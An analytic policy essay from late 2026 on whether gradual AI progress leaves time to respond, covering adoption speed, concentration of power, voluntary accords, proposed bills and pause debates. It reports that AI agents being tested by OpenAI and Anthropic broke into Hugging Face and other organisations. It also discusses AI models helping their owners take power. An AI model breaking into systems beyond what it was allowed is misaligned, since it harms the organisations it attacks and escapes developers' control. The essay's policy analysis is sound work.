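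The politics may soon change, as Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes a new cross-party group of more than two dozen House members who plan to investigate AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond.

### Why small steps may not cause alarm

In December 2025, Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* warned that people can't prepare for progress they don't notice. The longest time horizon METR had measured had roughly quadrupled in a year. Most ChatGPT users saw little difference, because earlier models could already answer their everyday questions. The largest gains came in small steps and were in programming agents, which few journalists or policymakers used.

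If people compare each model only with the one before, they may never see a change that seems large enough to act on. A sudden leap would be harder to ignore, though more dangerous in other ways.

Public concern was nevertheless high by late 2026. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. The exit poll combined the two issues, so some of these voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about dangerous models.

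By then AI agents had broken into real organisations and company leaders had issued public warnings. The polls can't separate the effects of these events from those of ordinary experience with AI. But if people take notice only after a serious incident, they will lose part of the time that gradual progress gives them to respond.

### AI as a "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument that society will have much longer to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades, with people and institutions in control throughout.

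Their argument separates a technology's invention from its spread. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan gives an example of each stage:

1. Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
2. Companies turn them into products, such as a code editor with AI.
3. Early adopters try the products, for example by making simple apps.
4. People and organisations adapt their habits and ways of working.

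A better model speeds up only the first stage directly. A hospital that buys an AI system still has to test it, train its staff, connect the system to old software and decide who is liable for mistakes. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds court cases, regulation and political resistance to these delays, and argues that competition won't simply remove them.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the electrification of factories as a precedent. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned their buildings and methods around electricity, which took decades.

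According to a course page from Aalborg University, Denmark can mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is a normal technology, but might need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional.

### How fast businesses are adopting AI

In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At that rate of 0.5 percentage points a month, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031. If adoption instead follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, it would reach half by late 2029, based on the same two figures.

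If time horizons doubled every four months, they would have quadrupled during those eight months. So adoption has been much slower than improvement, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But the survey counts a firm that uses AI for occasional emails the same as one that has automated most of its work, so a firm could go from the first to the second without changing the total.

The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI an ordinary tool. Some of AI's most important uses don't require wide adoption. Anthropic can speed up its research if a few thousand employees use AI well. Hugging Face didn't have to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to attack it. Slow adoption therefore delays the uses people choose for themselves without protecting them from what others do with AI.

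### When one sector changes quickly

Steady progress can also cause sudden change in part of the economy. In November 2026 the economist Noah Smith argued on his blog, Noahpinion, that businesses adopt a technology once it is useful enough to be worth the cost, and that productivity in that part of the economy then rises very quickly for a short time. He cites research by Fiszbein and others on electrification and by Bartel on computerised machinery, and describes the result as many "little local Singularities".

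This can be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's use of the same history, though the two seem to conflict. Suppose AI becomes worth adopting in one more of an economy's 20 industries each year, and each industry then takes two years to change. The whole economy takes about two decades to change and national statistics rise smoothly, but a worker in any one industry has only two years to adjust.

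National adoption figures may therefore give little warning to the people affected first. They are also a poor guide to political danger, because some sectors matter far more than their size suggests. If AI became good enough for policing or military command while most shops and schools still made little use of it, power could shift quickly even if the economy looked much the same.

### Who adopts first

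Slow adoption could concentrate power. AI developers can use a model before anyone else, and they have the most computing power and expertise to run it. Security agencies can also move early if they have large budgets, secret programmes and leaders who fear a foreign rival. Courts, legislatures and newspapers, which are supposed to check both, may take years to learn to use the same systems.

Suppose most organisations begin to use a new AI ability two years after its developer does. If time horizons double every seven months, the developer's systems can by then handle tasks 11 times as long as they could at first, or 64 times as long if time horizons double every four months. Late adopters can close much of this gap by buying a current model, but the developer still has two years to use its advantage.

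The US government has started to prepare for early military use. Transformer reported that the Senate's defence bill for 2026 would require the defence secretary to set up a committee on the adoption and risks of advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. Such a committee could make adoption safer, but it would do less to limit power if legislators and courts lacked comparable expertise.

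Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is reassuring about how quickly ordinary organisations will hand decisions to AI, but less so about a small group that can avoid the usual delays. A government can exempt its security agencies from rules that slow everyone else down, and a developer can use its own model internally without approval unless the law requires it.

### What followed the 2026 break-ins

Events in 2026 tested whether people learn from early warnings. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

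The companies responded first. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, so the pauses didn't stop its progress for long.

About 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development.

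Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in an essay on 12 September and returned to them in November. As *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes them, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic has committed to the first step and begun working with such evaluators.

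Late in September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

- technical controls on models during training and use
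- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the work

On 3 December the companies that signed the AI accord agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a standard method of testing.

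The White House also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it told AI companies to report incidents. Its timetable is 120 days, which is about how long time horizons now take to double.

State laws provided some binding rules. California had passed an AI law by the end of 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal news service Mondaq. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators passed both laws before the break-ins, so neither is evidence that lawmakers learned from them.

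The first responses came within weeks, and the accord came about 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Gradual progress therefore gave people something to react to and time for a first response. But by early December, Congress had not turned any of these responses into federal law.

### Preventing accidents and limiting power

Most of these measures are meant to stop AI systems from doing things their developers didn't intend. A model could pass every such test and still help its owner take power, because it would be doing what the owner wanted.

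| Response | Effect on accidents | Effect on concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | Give staff time to improve safety and security | Little, since the company decides when to resume |
| Employees' statement | Could lead to shared tools for slowing down | None unless governments act on it |
| Embedded evaluators | Can find unsafe practices early | Can expose secret models or uses, if free to report them |
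| White House accord | Adds controls and audits | The board committee is a modest check on executives |
| State laws | Bring incidents and safety plans into the open | Help outsiders watch companies, but don't cap what they can build |
| US–China channel | Could stop an accident from becoming a conflict | Doesn't limit how either government uses AI at home |

Evaluators embedded in a company could do the most to reveal a concentration of power inside it, but their value depends on whether they can publish what they find. METR could publish only part of what it found at Anthropic.

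None of the measures in the table does much to restrain a government, and the Super Intelligence Force may even add to the executive's advantage over everyone else. Its head is also the director of national intelligence, and its members include the vice-president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). If companies report incidents to this group but not to Congress or the public, the executive gains information that those who should supervise it don't get.

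Three bills would go further. Hashim and colleagues say each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave more to independent reviewers and set no binding federal safety standards.

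The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and have them test models even before internal use. That would help outsiders know more about the models a company has. A regulator could also require companies to keep people in charge of AI research and to limit how fast capabilities or inputs such as computing power grow.

These powers would limit companies by strengthening the executive. A president who controlled the regulator could approve a favoured company's models and delay its rivals'. Informal pressure is also a danger. Lau and colleagues report that in November Trump pressed the chipmaker Nvidia's directors to reinstate its chief executive, and they did. Published standards, court review and reports to Congress would make favouritism harder.

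### Releasing AI in steps

Some people argue that developers should make AI's arrival gradual by releasing each improved system soon after they build it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many at the company thought an early start and a slow takeoff would be safest.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post by two outsiders who weren't fully convinced themselves, reconstructs the reasoning:

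1. Small, slow steps let safety research and regulation keep up, and let each generation of AI help make the next one safe.
2. Such steps are more likely if AGI comes soon, while few companies lead the field and there is little unused computing power.
3. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can study powerful systems and governments can respond to real problems.
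4. It is therefore worth reaching takeoff sooner if that makes it last longer.

The post also argues that if one developer withholds a system, another may deploy a similar one later, and the public then faces a larger jump in ability.

One reader objected that a company can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because the technology largely determines how fast takeoff happens. The second step has become weaker since the post appeared in 2023. It relied partly on all frontier developers being Western, which made coordination easier, but Chinese companies are now only months behind. Early release also gives rivals and attackers the same system as everyone else. Anthropic's staged release of Claude Mythos Preview was a compromise that gave defenders a head start.

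### Would a pause make a later jump worse?

The same reasoning counts against a pause, because computing power could build up while developers wait. If the amount available triples every year, developers could use nine times as much after a two-year ban on large training runs, but less than 15% more after a six-week delay.

But a pause could end gradually if regulators raised the limit on training runs in stages. Governments could also slow the production of chips. One reader of the post thought this would be easier than controlling software, because chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain in several countries.

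Even a pause that creates an overhang might be worthwhile. Another reader guessed that if we stopped for six months now, we would lose about three months later, when progress would be faster. If a month during takeoff is worth less than two months today, the pause is still a net gain. The reader who commented on chips thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research. On that view, the three lost months would be worth 30 months today, and the pause would be a mistake. Neither figure was measured, and the right ratio may differ between legislators and researchers.

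### What slowing down can buy

Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between about a tenth and a quarter of such a lead over China. The loss is probably smaller, because smaller-scale research has continued, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026).

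Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. It also reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, and that the company wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A law with outside inspection would address much of the objection and treat competitors alike, whereas a voluntary delay puts the most careful company at a disadvantage.

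Smith doubts that slowing AI progress would help much if an intelligence explosion is possible. Halving the pace might move the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, which he describes as only "a few extra years". He thinks only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe governments could arrange one. He expects alignment research to fall behind as soon as the explosion begins.

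This objection is stronger against slowing down as a permanent solution than against slowing down to let institutions catch up. Two extra years would be enough for the SAFE AI Act's 18-month measures to take effect, and five years is longer than the EU took to pass its AI Act. But the extra time would help only if legislators used it, and developers would have to slow their internal research as well as their releases.

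Others want a much longer slowdown. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place, according to Common Dreams. The statistician Will Fithian, also quoted there, wants companies to stop training frontier models while the United States negotiates with China. He argues that democratic governments should set the pace, which would take power from the industry's leaders.

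Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's effort to stay ahead pushes its rivals to go faster. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about a deal. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

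Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. By Amodei's figures, the United States probably can't slow down for that long alone, since even a two-year delay would be at least twice as long as its usual lead over China. A joint slowdown with China could last longer, but it would give both governments great influence over who may build advanced AI. Keeping that influence in check would require each government to answer to courts, legislators or citizens at home, and such constraints are far weaker in China.
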